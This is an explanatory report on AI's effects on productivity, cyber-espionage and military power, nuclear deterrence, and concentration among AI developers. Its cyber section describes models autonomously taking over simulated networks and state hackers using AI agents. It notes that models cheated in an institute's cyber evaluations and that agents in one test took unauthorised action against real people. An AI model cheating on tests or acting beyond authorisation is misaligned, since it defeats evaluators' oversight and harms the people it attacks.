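These figures nevertheless fit poorly with Acemoglu's forecast. He assumed that over ten years firms would use AI for tasks worth 4.6% of output, yet workers were using it in 5.7% of their hours less than three years after ChatGPT's release. If AI makes workers 15 to 30% more productive in those hours, then with his labour share of 53.5%, output would rise by about 0.5 to 0.9%, roughly what he expects in a decade. Either his forecast is too low, or much of the time people save does not become output.

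### The dispute over productivity in 2025

Early in 2026, Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the past decade. He saw this as a sign that AI was beginning to raise productivity. The Decoder notes that he co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI. The Economist estimated growth of 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average.

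The two estimates used different figures for the economy's growth in the last quarter of 2025. Brynjolfsson used an annual rate of 3.7%, while The Economist used 1.4%, from data published on 20 February. Measured productivity growth also depends on which periods are compared. In the first official release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, productivity was 2.8% higher in that quarter than a year earlier, but its average for the whole of 2025 was only 2.2% higher than in 2024.

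The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a revised annual figure of 2.3%, about halfway between the two estimates. Productivity growth slowed while the use of AI was spreading, from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Since late 2019 it has averaged 2.2% a year, above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but no higher than the average since 1947.

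Economists also disagree about what caused the recent rise in productivity growth. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision and now sees signs of AI in the national figures. Carollo and colleagues think the improvement mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI. Their view fits the dates better, because Smith (2026), in *Something feels weird about this economy*, finds that productivity was already growing quickly in late 2023, when few firms could have reorganised around AI.

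Some of the growth in productivity may have nothing to do with technology. Stricter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low, which raises the national average even if nobody becomes more productive. Firms have also run their machines for longer. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure of productivity that excludes changes in how hard firms use people and equipment. It rose by only 0.2% in the year to the end of 2025, according to *Rast produktivnosti zaradi UI ne bo dosegla ravni računalniške revolucije*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo.

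Comparing industries is a better way to look for AI's effect, because economy-wide changes should affect the comparison less. Keynes, in *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?*, describes work published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis that compared each industry's productivity growth since the release of ChatGPT with its trend from 2015 to 2019. Growth exceeded the trend by the most in industries whose workers reported saving the most time with AI. The link became slightly stronger when the economists added data for the third quarter of 2025.

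This is probably the best sign so far of gains at a national scale, but it is weak evidence. Workers themselves estimated the time they saved, and the programmers METR studied were badly wrong about theirs. Industries that were becoming more innovative anyway may also have adopted AI first. Soto and colleagues sort industries into three broad groups by exposure to AI. They find that productivity grows faster in the most exposed group, but that the trends have been fairly steady over time. A study of British industries found no link between adopting AI and unusually fast growth.

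### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise national output before anyone uses it productively, because building a data centre counts as output even if it then stands empty. Suppose a country's spending on data centres rises from 1% to 2% of its output in one year. The increase adds about one percentage point to that year's growth if domestic firms supply everything, but only half a point if half the money goes on imported chips. If spending then stays at 2% of output, it adds very little to growth the following year.

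The economist Jason Furman estimated that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025. But calculations like his don't subtract imported equipment, and Carollo and colleagues estimate that about half of data-centre spending goes on imports. Soto and colleagues, who allow for imports, estimate that the contribution was meaningful but varied considerably from quarter to quarter.

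The construction boom may also have raised measured productivity. Smith cites the economist Ernie Tedeschi, who attributes a revival of manufacturing productivity to the building of data centres rather than to people using ChatGPT at work. The revival may not last, as manufacturing productivity rose by 1.8% in 2025 but by only 0.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

The AI boom has made some goods more expensive. American consumer prices for a category that includes video, audio and computing equipment rose almost 8% in the year to March 2026, after falling about 3% a year over the previous three years. Software prices rose too, possibly because companies were charging for new AI features. EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026) reports that Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, warned in November of this pressure on prices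 and said the timing and scale of AI's productivity gains were uncertain.

Spending will probably rise further. In 2025, companies announced plans for more than $1 trillion of new data centres, up from nearly $300 billion in 2024. In Carollo and colleagues' central scenario, investment related to data centres reaches an annual rate of more than $880 billion by the end of 2027, or over 2% of American output. Growth may therefore look strong for another year or more even if firms gain little from using AI.

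### A delay before the gains, or small gains

Brynjolfsson explains the weak effect so far by what he calls the productivity J-curve, in which official statistics understate productivity growth while firms reorganize around a new technology and overstate it afterward. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a month. The firm adopts AI and moves five of them to redesigning procedures and training colleagues, so output falls to 95. The statistics still count all 100 workers but leave out the new procedures the five are creating, so measured productivity falls by 5%. Once the redesign is complete, the five return to production and the firm makes 110 units. Measured productivity then rises by 16% from its low point, although the firm is only 10% more productive than when it started.

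Productivity growth was also disappointing for years after personal computers became common. It revived in the 1990s, largely because retailers used computers to reorganise deliveries and stock. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco think the United States may now be in the early stages of a comparable boom that will become clear only in hindsight.

AI could pay off sooner than computers did, because most firms don't have to buy much equipment to use it. Patria.cz's *AI má jiný investiční cyklus, než předchozí technologie* reports that additional capital accounts for only about 15% of the short-run productivity gains that American firms attribute to AI. Typical firms rent the technology by subscription. But they still seem to need time to learn how to use it, since developers in He and colleagues' study took nine months to double their output.

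Acemoglu thinks the gains are as small as they look, because AI speeds up a limited range of tasks and the benefit levels off once firms have applied it to those. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as finding it "difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" from what current models are meant to do. On this view, reorganising a hospital around AI would not help much if AI still couldn't do most of what nurses and surgeons do.

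Brynjolfsson wrote in early 2026 that the United States was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve into a "harvest phase". If he was right, productivity growth should soon have risen clearly above 2%. It was only 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, though that year began a few months before he wrote. In the latest quarter, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, but Brynjolfsson says that it takes several quarters to confirm a trend.

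If the delay lasts as long as it did with electricity, national productivity could stay close to its present trend into the 2030s, as Acemoglu's forecast also implies. Evidence from industries and firms could help show sooner which view is right. If firms are still learning, the most exposed industries should pull further ahead of the rest, and the companies that adopted AI first should sell more per employee, not just write more code. If Acemoglu is right, those early gains should level off even as firms spend more on AI.

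The first clear test may come when investment in data centres stops rising. Construction will then add little to growth, so any further acceleration will have to come mostly from the use of AI.

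## What today's systems have changed in security and warfare

States have taken up AI for hacking far faster than most firms have reorganised around it. In July 2026 a programmer published ARTEX, a free program whose AI agents test a network's defences by attacking it, largely without human help. By November, Microsoft had seen at least six hacking groups use it, some tied to the governments of China and North Korea, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). A spy agency can start using such a tool within weeks, but it is less clear that AI lets states do anything to one another that they couldn't do before.

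### Takeovers of simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, builds imitation company networks and counts how often a model takes them over by itself. One network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results from May for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The figures for Zero Energy, a harder network that AISI first reported on in December, come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

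| Simulated network | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

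AISI left weaknesses in its earlier networks for the models to find, but it planted none in Zero Energy and protected it much more strongly. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168, so a government could pay for ten thousand such runs with less than $2 million.

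Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration error let the models start closer to their target than AISI intended. AISI had also reported in July that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, which makes any single score harder to interpret. But AISI thinks a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

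Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reached a more cautious conclusion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model succeeded in every exercise on finding and exploiting weaknesses, compared with 85% for Sol, but it failed to attack fully hardened targets. It was also hardly better at avoiding detection, scoring 52% against Sol's 51%. The two evaluations are compatible if Irregular uses a stricter definition of "hardened" than AISI does. Together they suggest that the newest models have become much better at breaking in but hardly better at staying hidden. That limitation matters less to a thief who needs an hour inside a network than to a state that wants to read a rival's messages for years, or to hide in an air-defence network until a war begins.

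### Attacks on real governments and companies

Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that suspected Chinese state hackers had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks and government agencies, and had broken into several. Newsmax's *Foreign Spies Deploying AI in Cyberattacks* (2025), citing an Axios article, reports that Anthropic called this the first documented espionage operation of its kind and estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work.

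The attacks of autumn 2026 were larger. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* reports that a group aligned with the Chinese state used ARTEX to try to get into the accounts of more than 2,250 organisations. Most attempts failed, but Microsoft says the group gained lasting, privileged access at many organisations, in some cases within three hours.

Several governments also reported attacks:

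- The European Commission took several applications offline after what it called an "AI generated cyber campaign", and did not say who was responsible (Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026)).
- In Canada, a breach of the system that issues export permits for weapons and other controlled goods affected 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents (BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada's military export system, government says*).
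- An attack on Britain's welfare department forced some of its services offline, and the prime minister said AI tools had made it possible (ETV Bharat's *Canadian Government Detects Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack, Warns Some Services May Go Offline* (2026)).
- In the United States, hackers got into an unclassified system that the CIA and at least two other spy agencies use. Their classified systems, which are generally not connected to the internet, were unaffected (WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA's unclassified computer system* (2026)).

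American officials think that hackers tied to China were most likely behind the last of these, according to a New York Times report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *China-Linked Hackers Suspected In Cyber Mayhem Of CIA, FBI Systems* (2026). The officials were not named, and the investigation was still at an early stage.

State hackers achieved as much before they had such tools. By December 2024, the Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into at least eight American telephone companies, stolen call records and listened to the calls of people in politics. Microsoft says ARTEX introduces no new techniques and does nothing by default to hide its activity. So far, AI seems to have made espionage faster and cheaper without changing what spies can achieve. Speed still matters, because a group that can try thousands of organisations in a few weeks will find the careless ones. But as far as governments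 have disclosed, none of these attacks disabled a weapon or stopped an army from receiving its orders.

### Whether defenders gain as much

In August 2026 OpenAI delayed the release of Astra because the model had shown critical hacking abilities in safety tests. A few days later, the company offered vetted defenders a version of Sol that refuses fewer security requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The public versions of Astra have guardrails against cyberattacks. OpenAI is in effect trying to give defenders a head start.

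Closed AI models' head start in hacking may last about half a year. AISI found in 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. A developer can't monitor or withdraw a model once people are running it on their own computers.

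Defenders have used the time to look for weaknesses in their own systems. An NCSC official quoted in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"* says the British government is finding flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. When AISI tested its own research platform with several models, each found something worth fixing.

A software flaw remains useful to attackers until everyone has fixed it. In October, researchers used AI to find old weaknesses in PHP, the programming language behind many websites, so European governments took sites offline. The discovery will make those sites safer in the long run, but attackers also learned from it where to look. If 95 of 100 hospitals install a fix on the first day, the other five are in more danger than they were before the announcement.

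Attackers appear to have gained more in the short run. Reuters surveyed 16 companies that respond to cyberattacks, insure against them or sell technology, and most reported sharp increases in October, many of them between 30% and 100%. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* reports that one Israeli firm turned away as many victims in one day as in the first half of the year. But these companies profit from alarm, and not all of them saw a rise. LB.ua's *Компанії з кібербезпеки відмовляють жертвам хакерів через різке зростання ШІ-атак* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same survey, notes that Sophos and Huntress had no more cases than a year earlier. At Rapid7, the total rose by 41% while the number of critical incidents stayed the same, as one would expect if AI had increased attempted attacks more than successful ones.

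### Intelligence, targeting and drones

Armies use today's systems mainly to sort information. In March 2025 NATO bought the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir, about six months after setting out its requirements, which is very fast for a military purchase. Maven combines satellite images, drone video and written reports so that staff can follow a battle and choose targets. It uses both language models and older image recognition.

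The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen to nearly 200 times its level before the Hamas attack of October 2023. The military used it to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, which officers then compared with the results of Israel's own targeting systems. One intelligence officer said people had come under suspicion because of a spreadsheet that turned out to list school pupils taking exams. So the AI can save analysts much time but also add to the number of innocent people they have to rule out. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that American forces had used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but the public doesn't know what Claude did or whether it made any difference.

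The clearest effect on fighting comes from narrow AI. Jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot just before the drone reaches its target. Ukrainian companies have added software that runs on a cheap chip and can only recognise the target and steer the drone over the last stretch. Kateryna Bondar (2025) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, estimates that this raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army that needed five to ten drones for each hit would need fewer than two.

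In June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian airbases with 117 small drones that its agents had smuggled into Russia in lorries. Ukraine's security service claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit and about ten destroyed. Human pilots flew the drones, and the service said that AI took over the steering when a drone lost its signal. But the attack depended above all on a year and a half of secret preparation. Some of the aircraft were bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, so the operation was also a rare attack on part of a nuclear force, though it left Russia's missiles and submarines untouched.

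### Power for those who adopt AI best

Michael Horowitz (2018), a political scientist, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that AI is more like the combustion engine than a weapon. He expects inventions from commercial companies to spread quickly, so the first country to have them would gain little lasting advantage. Armies would then differ mostly in how well they reorganise to use AI. The usual example is the aircraft carrier. Britain built the first ones, but the American and Japanese navies went further in making aircraft the centre of a fleet.

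In *Engines of Power*, Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe (2021) use the history of electricity to study how AI might affect military power. Armed forces adopted electricity over decades through many separate uses, including the telegraph, searchlights, radio and radar. They conclude that a general-purpose technology strengthens armed forces slowly, and most in countries whose civilian industry already uses it widely.

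Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) extends the argument to national power as a whole. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry, one of the most advanced industries of the time, but the United States became the strongest economy. Ding credits the large number of ordinary mechanical engineers who made it possible for machine tools to spread through American industry. Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of chips in the 1980s without overtaking the United States, where computers spread more widely. On this theory, a country with a slightly worse AI model and a million people who can use it well will do better than one with the best model and few such people.

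Events in 2025 and 2026 support Horowitz's view that inventors gain little from their inventions. A Chinese engineer published ARTEX, and within months North Korean spies and ordinary criminals were using it. Drone guidance spread similarly, and Russia fielded its own versions. Ukraine, which has far less money than Russia, improved its drones quickly because front-line units could tell manufacturers what had failed.

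North Korea is harder to fit into Ding and Dafoe's account. It has almost no civilian AI industry and very few firms that use AI, but its hackers adopted the new tools as quickly as China's. Hacking needs a small skilled group and a good model, which someone else can supply. A broad industrial base probably matters much more for logistics and for drones, which an army needs by the million. If so, Ding and Dafoe's theory describes the effect of AI on war between large armies better than its effect on espionage and sabotage.

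### Power for whoever gets there first

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) take the opposite view of leads in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Their paper is about AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Like Bostrom, they think sole control of such AI, and of the weapons it could invent, might let a state dominate all others.

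If a state raced for dominance in AI, its rivals could spy on the project, corrupt its training runs, or in the extreme case bomb its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and they think it could deter states from racing.

The analogy has weaknesses. A nuclear attack is obvious, but a government may not know how close a rival's laboratory is to a breakthrough, or whether its own sabotage set the laboratory back by a week or a year. A laboratory can also keep copies of its work in several places. But the fictional company in the Zero Energy test does secret commercial research, so it resembles an AI developer more than a missile base. If models can take over networks like that company's, sabotage and theft become easier, and a lead in AI would be harder to keep.

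Today's systems can't show whether the theory is right, because it concerns AI that doesn't exist. But AISI's results are some evidence of how much a short lead is worth. Sol, which OpenAI was still preparing for defenders in August, never solved Zero Energy, but Astra, which followed in September, solved it in every completed run. A gap of months can therefore separate complete failure from complete success at a particular task, which counts against the common reply that a rival a few months behind is nearly as strong. The results don't show that the leader could use that gap to become dominant before the rival caught up, and nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that it could.

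### Submarines, mobile missiles and command systems

A state with nuclear weapons deters an attack by making sure that enough of them would survive to retaliate. To overcome this deterrent, an attacker would have to destroy or disable nearly all of them at almost the same moment, and would have to be confident of success beforehand, since it could not rehearse the attack.

Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear force to destroy. Suppose a country has four missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 90% chance of sinking each one before it can fire. If the four attempts are independent, the attacker sinks all four only 66% of the time. To be 99% sure of sinking them all, it needs a 99.75% chance of sinking each one, and a single surviving submarine can carry dozens of warheads. But the attempts may not be independent. A new way of detecting submarines might reveal all of them at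 once, so it would help the attacker much more than a small improvement in existing methods.

AI could help pick out faint signs of a submarine from noisy recordings. But it can't recover a signal that no sensor picked up, and seawater blocks light and most radio waves within a short distance. The attacker would need sensors across huge areas of ocean, and ships, aircraft or weapons near enough to act on what they found. To train the AI, the attacker would also need recordings of the enemy's quietest submarines, which are scarce because those submarines are quiet. Today's systems might speed up the design of better sensors, but building and placing them would take years, and during that time the other side could make its submarines quieter or add decoys.

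Mobile missiles are more exposed, because satellites and drones can detect the lorries that carry them, but an attacker has to strike before the lorries move too far. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. In that time, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was last seen, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. If the attacker's missile takes 10 minutes, the area falls to about 140 square kilometres, which a few warheads might cover. Image recognition already helps analysts find vehicles in more pictures than they could look at themselves, and systems like Maven could shorten the delay between a sighting and an order to fire. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), before language models arrived, that better sensors and more accurate weapons were making nuclear forces much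 easier to destroy. The danger is greatest for a country with few launchers and few roads. Russia and China can spread their launchers over far larger areas, hide them in forests and tunnels, and build cheap decoys that the software mistakes for real launchers.

The attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate. Astra's hacking ability seems most relevant here, but unlike Zero Energy, a command network has staff watching it all the time and several independent channels, and much of it has no connection to the internet. The intruder would also have to remain unnoticed until the day of the attack, and evading detection is the skill that improved least between Sol and Astra. Some countries have prepared for the complete loss of command. Each British missile submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister with orders to follow if the government no longer exists.

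Today's systems therefore help with parts of each task, most of all with finding mobile launchers, but are far from completing all of them together. Much better AI would still need sensors and weapons to be built, although it might invent a shortcut that nobody has thought of. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's argument depends on that possibility, which neither history nor present tests can rule out.

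Deterrence can become less stable long before anyone could carry out a perfect first strike. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn (2018) of the research organisation RAND pointed out that a state may react to what it fears an enemy's AI can do. It might build more missiles, move them out of their bases in a crisis, or plan to fire on the first warning of an attack. Each of these makes an accidental war more likely. Hacking adds to the danger because a government that finds an intruder in its warning system can't easily tell spying from preparation for an attack. AI agents may also go further than their operators intend. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that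 people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement doesn't cover the systems that supply those people with information.

Most of the evidence that would settle these questions is secret. The public tests involve company networks without defenders, and attacks become public only if somebody notices them. No government has published trials of AI against military networks or submarines. A state that had learned to track its rival's submarines would have a strong reason to hide it, since the rival would change how its submarines operate if it found out.

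## How a few firms and owners could take most of the gains

If AI makes a country richer, the gain can reach customers as lower prices, workers as higher pay, or owners as profit. Competition between developers limits their profits. But even fierce competition would not protect wages if machines could do all the work, because the income would then go to whoever owned the machines.

### Why a few developers might dominate

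A developer pays for research and training before it sells anything, and the cost is the same no matter how many customers it gets. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and its own use of Claude, or 36 cents for every dollar of sales. A rival that spent the same amount but had a tenth of the sales would spend $3.60 for every dollar of sales.

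Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra examine this cost structure in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025). They find economies of scale, as in this example, and economies of scope, because one model can serve both lawyers and programmers. They describe current competition as fierce but think these economies could concentrate the market later. Their worries include the market tipping towards a single firm and vertical integration, in which a company that owns cloud computing or popular software also owns a model and can favour it over others.

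Scarce chips and electricity favour developers that can order early, and few newcomers could raise the sums that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed. Anthropic, which has more demand than its computing can serve, has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI's computing commitments come to around $750 billion by the end of the decade, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times.

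The suppliers get a large part of this money. Cape Fear Advisors report in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. Google and Amazon each sell computing to Anthropic, resell its models and own a stake in it worth more than $100 billion. But the small number of firms doesn't prove that they can overcharge. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that efficient firms can win a large share of a market even when competition hasn't weakened.

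Learning from users could further strengthen the leading firm. More users produce more examples of what works, which improve the model and attract more users. In simulations in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a strong enough loop turns a market with several competitors into a monopoly. Recent events suggest that the real loop is weaker. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. Yet Anthropic overtook OpenAI in sales in 2026, largely through programming tools. Casual conversations may teach a model little about programming.

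Customers may also stay with a supplier because switching would mean redoing some of the work of connecting a model to their records and teaching staff to check its results. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that customers who spent $100 on Claude a year earlier were spending about $900 by September 2026. That increase shows demand for Claude rather than difficulty leaving. Anthropic charges mostly by use, so a customer can cut its spending quickly. Its five largest customers bring in about a quarter of its revenue, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports the company's warning that large customers could reduce or stop their spending.

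### How long a lead has to last

Suppose a developer spends $6 billion on a model that customers will want for a year. As long as no rival has an equal model, the developer earns $1 billion a month after the cost of serving customers. Once a rival matches it, prices fall and the developer earns $200 million a month.

| Length of the lead | Earned before rivals match | Earned afterwards | Result after training costs |
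|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $3.0 billion | $1.8 billion | Loss of $1.2 billion |
| 4½ months | $4.5 billion | $1.5 billion | Breaks even |
| 6 months | $6.0 billion | $1.2 billion | Profit of $1.2 billion |
| 12 months | $12.0 billion | None | Profit of $6.0 billion |

A rival that arrives after six months and earns the same $200 million a month makes only $1.2 billion by the end of the year. That doesn't cover a training bill of $6 billion, so the rival has to copy the leader cheaply or fund the training from another business. The leader, meanwhile, can put its profit towards its next model.

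If that next model costs $12 billion and the market hasn't grown, the developer needs a one-year lead to break even. If the market has also doubled, a lead of four and a half months is again enough. So whether the number of developers shrinks depends partly on whether sales grow as fast as training costs.

Short leads don't guarantee lasting competition either. If nobody recovers the cost of training, the survivors may be companies such as Google and Meta, which can pay for models out of advertising. Anthropic has no advertising income and has to keep paying for new models. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports that models released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A developer whose AI speeds up its own research might stretch a lead of months into years. Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's prospectus as making this its core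 business plan, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

### Open models and falling prices

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026. An earlier Epoch estimate was three months. Epoch's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking at six to seven months. These may all be underestimates. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't train for, and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. If that holds for Epoch's general index, the true lag is nearer eight months than four. In the example above, a lag of eight months instead of four would turn a small loss into a comfortable profit.

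Open models have nevertheless become good enough to sell. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's famous R1 model of January 2025, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

Few people use open models so far. Carollo and colleagues cite a March 2026 poll in which fewer than 6% of consumers who used AI used open models, and company spending data that show a similarly low share among American businesses. Use is growing much faster among programmers who send requests through platforms that offer many models. On one of these, Vercel, open models handled 13% of the text in April and more than half in August, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. But Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the money spent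 there. Customers probably give routine work to the cheapest model that can do it and pay more where mistakes would be serious.

AI prices have fallen steeply while Anthropic's margin after serving costs has risen, so falling prices don't prove that competition has removed the profit. The price of AI text processing fell 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents, according to Morningstar figures quoted by Yeni Şafak. OpenAI made a fivefold price cut in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. Yet Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of sales after serving costs in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier. The shortage of computing helped, since Anthropic could sell everything it could run. The 85 cents leave out the cost of developing the next model. OnlyCFO calculates that counting half of research spending as a cost of present sales would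 lower the figure to about 55 cents.

Carollo and colleagues write that "a handful of companies" dominate American AI development, naming OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's xAI. Several Chinese developers compete with them, mostly through open models. This is a small number of firms for such an important product, but no leading paid model has stayed ahead for long.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

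Reports often set the two companies' revenues side by side, although the figures are not equally reliable.

| Company and period | Revenue | Standing of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | From its prospectus, filed with the American regulator |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | From audited accounts that leaked to a journalist |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | From its amended prospectus |
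| OpenAI, July to September 2026 | About $10 billion | From an unnamed person, after a call with investors |
| OpenAI, yearly rate at the end of November 2026 | About $50 billion | From unnamed people; its finance chief gave nearly the same figure for September |

OpenAI calculates its yearly revenue rate by adding current subscriptions to a projection of recent use, so the rate is not money the company has received. One widely reported estimate had been about $70 billion. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes part of the reduction to different accounting. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* reports that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so exact comparisons are doubtful.

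OpenAI sold almost three times as much as Anthropic in 2025, but Anthropic sold about 70% more than OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. Accounting can't easily explain a change that large. A leader in this market can lose its place within a year, though so far the lead has passed to another of the same few firms. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, and OpenAI had one of $10.9 billion, according to a single source quoted by The Information. Much of the gain now goes to customers and to suppliers of chips and computing.

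Control is even more concentrated than sales. Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold one share that carries 50.1% of the votes and no right to profits, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust with no financial interest in the company appoints a majority of the directors. People who buy the stock therefore get a share of the income but little say over how Anthropic uses its models.

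### Countries with and without chips

No country controls the whole supply of advanced chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of them. TSMC manufactures them, mainly in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and has revised the rules several times. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the bans on chips, not money.

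The chip restrictions haven't kept Chinese developers far behind. GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 are both Chinese, so Chinese developers are at most about as far behind as open-weight models are. This doesn't show that the restrictions have failed, because nobody knows how close Chinese developers would be with all the chips they wanted.

Export controls on chips could matter more if AI reached human level, because a country's stock of chips would limit how many AI workers it could run. Open-weight models would not remove this limit, since a country that downloaded one would still need chips to run it.

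Countries without a leading developer can rent foreign models or run open ones, and they benefit from falling prices. If Ding is right that broad use matters more than invention, they could gain a great deal. But a foreign company or government can cut off a rented model, and most of the profit is made abroad. A few of these countries have something that developers need. Taiwan and the Netherlands are important to chipmaking, and American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states because of their oil.

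### When the machines replace labour

So far, poor countries could catch up with rich ones by giving their workers better equipment, which could make them much more productive. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation would end this. Incomes per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country started with. Natural resources would help poor countries only a little at first, since resources earn a small share of world income and foreigners own many of those in poor countries.

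Trammell and Patel's main argument concerns inequality between people. The economist Thomas Piketty claimed in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate without limit, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. As long as machines needed workers, they argue, extra capital earned less and raised wages, which kept capital owners' share of income between 20 and 40% in developed countries. Under full automation, extra capital would keep its value, and the owners' share would rise towards 100%.

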